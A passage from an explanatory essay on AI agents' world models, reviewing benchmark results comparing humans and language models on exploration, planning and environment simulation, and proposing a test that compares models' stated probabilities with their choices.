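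- **Masked prediction.** The agent sees a partly hidden sequence of events and chooses which of six images completes the last frame.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes while the agent is interacting with the world, and the agent has to report when.
- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a specified arrangement, without resets.

The planning test measures a model that the agent uses when it acts. Masked prediction measures the answers the agent gives on request. Change detection in effect does the same, although in that test the agent also chooses what to observe.

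Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People did better on all three tests and in every world. But the "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts by different people, whereas each model had one attempt. When scoring is pass or fail, a problem that only five of the 20 people solved counts as a human success, while a model with the same 25% chance of solving it would score 0.25 on average. The researchers chose this percentile to represent an engaged participant, since many online volunteers make little effort, but this choice makes the gap look larger than it would against the average person.

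While exploring, people used about an eighth of their distinct actions on resets and another eighth on waiting to see what would happen. For every model, resets and waiting together made up less than 7%, and Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to check whether an effect is reliable. Some models also detected that the test contradicted a rule they had inferred but still answered according to that rule.

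None of this is evidence against the theorems, because the models often failed at planning. Where people succeeded with the same information, the task was clearly possible. Testing one planning goal per world is also far too little to measure regret over a set of goals. The models date from 2025, and ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games suggest that newer systems are considerably better at this kind of exploration.

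### Language models as simulators

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same language models both as agents and as simulators. One of their environments is ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent might have to find a mug and put it in a cupboard. As agents, the models chose actions in the household, and as simulators they predicted its exact response to an action, given the history.

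| Model | Tasks completed as an agent | Correct predictions, no examples | Correct predictions, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 45% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 50% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 35% | 67% |

Without examples, GPT-5 was the worst simulator in the table, although it was the best agent. GPT-4o-mini predicted more responses correctly but completed hardly any tasks. Exact matching probably explains much of this mismatch, since it counts a prediction with the right content but the wrong phrasing as false. Three examples of the expected format nearly doubled GPT-5's simulation score. The simulators also received a full description of the household at the start, but the agents did not.

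GPT-5 fails 9% of these tasks, so its average regret on them is at most 0.09. That comes closer to a competence premise than most of the results above, but the researchers didn't report regret for each goal or set any diagnostic goals. GPT-5's prediction score of 35% can't contradict the theorem either, because the score measures the predictions GPT-5 writes when asked, while the theorem concerns the model computable from its choices.

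The researchers also trained two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as simulators. Both predicted more than 99% of ALFWorld's responses. To test longer sequences, the researchers let an agent act in the simulated household and then repeated its actions in ALFWorld itself. Actions GPT-5 chose in the smaller simulator succeeded 87% of the time when repeated, compared with 91% when it acted in ALFWorld directly. The simulator was less reliable for WebShop, an online shopping environment, where repeated actions succeeded on average 67% as often as direct ones. Supplying real search results at the start removed almost all of this gap for GPT-4o.

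As with the taxi routes, accuracy depended on the range of behaviour in the training data. The simulators had learned from GPT-4o's actions and were less accurate for agents that behaved differently. In SciWorld, an environment of simple science experiments, repeated actions by GPT-4o-mini succeeded 49% as often as its direct ones. Training the simulator on a mixture of four agents' behaviour raised the figure to 81%.

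A simulator of this kind is separate from the agent, so even a perfect one isn't evidence of what the agent's network contains. It becomes part of the policy when the agent consults it before acting. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be reversed, so Li and colleagues had agents check each purchase with the simulator first. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% and GPT-5's from 51% to 53%. More checks didn't always help. A transition model found in this agent might be outside the language model, like the code that Astra wrote for its games.

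### Stating the rules and using them

A system can describe an environment correctly and still act badly in it because planning is harder than answering questions. A question about what will happen if the robot turns the bolt already singles out the relevant action. To make a plan, the robot has to identify that action itself, compare it with others and predict several steps ahead. Small errors also accumulate. GPT-4o-mini predicted 64% of ALFWorld's responses correctly after three examples. If its errors were independent, it would predict all ten steps of a plan correctly only about 1% of the time. Some models also fail to use abilities they have, even when the task is short. For example, some could measure blocks well but skipped the measurement when it was part of a larger task.

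In the opposite case, an agent learns what to do after each common history without learning which histories lead to the same place. Suppose the maintenance robot enters the workshop by the east door on 99 days out of 100 and has learned to turn left for the toolbox. On the other day it enters by the west door, turns left again and fails. Its choices imply two incompatible floor plans, but its average regret is only 0.01. Ordinary tests will rarely detect this because they mostly repeat the common histories.

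A tester could look for both problems in the imaginary lever device described earlier, where the model reads a log of past pulls and then bets on future ones. If lever B turned the blue light green in 120 of 200 logged pulls, the model should press the right-hand button to bet on more than 10 successes in 20. The tester then gives it the same log with its lines reordered, which should not change its choice, and a log with only 80 successes, which should make it press the left-hand button. In separate conversations, the tester asks the model to state the probability for each log.

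A model that states about 0.6 for the first log but presses left has the right information and isn't using it to choose. If a second model states about 0.6 and presses right, but changes its choice when the tester reorders the lines, its success on the original log came partly from something other than the probability. A third model might press the correct button for every log but state a probability of 0.3 for the first. Its stated probabilities would be a poor guide to the model of the environment implied by its choices, so the tester should rely on the choices when checking the theorem's prediction.
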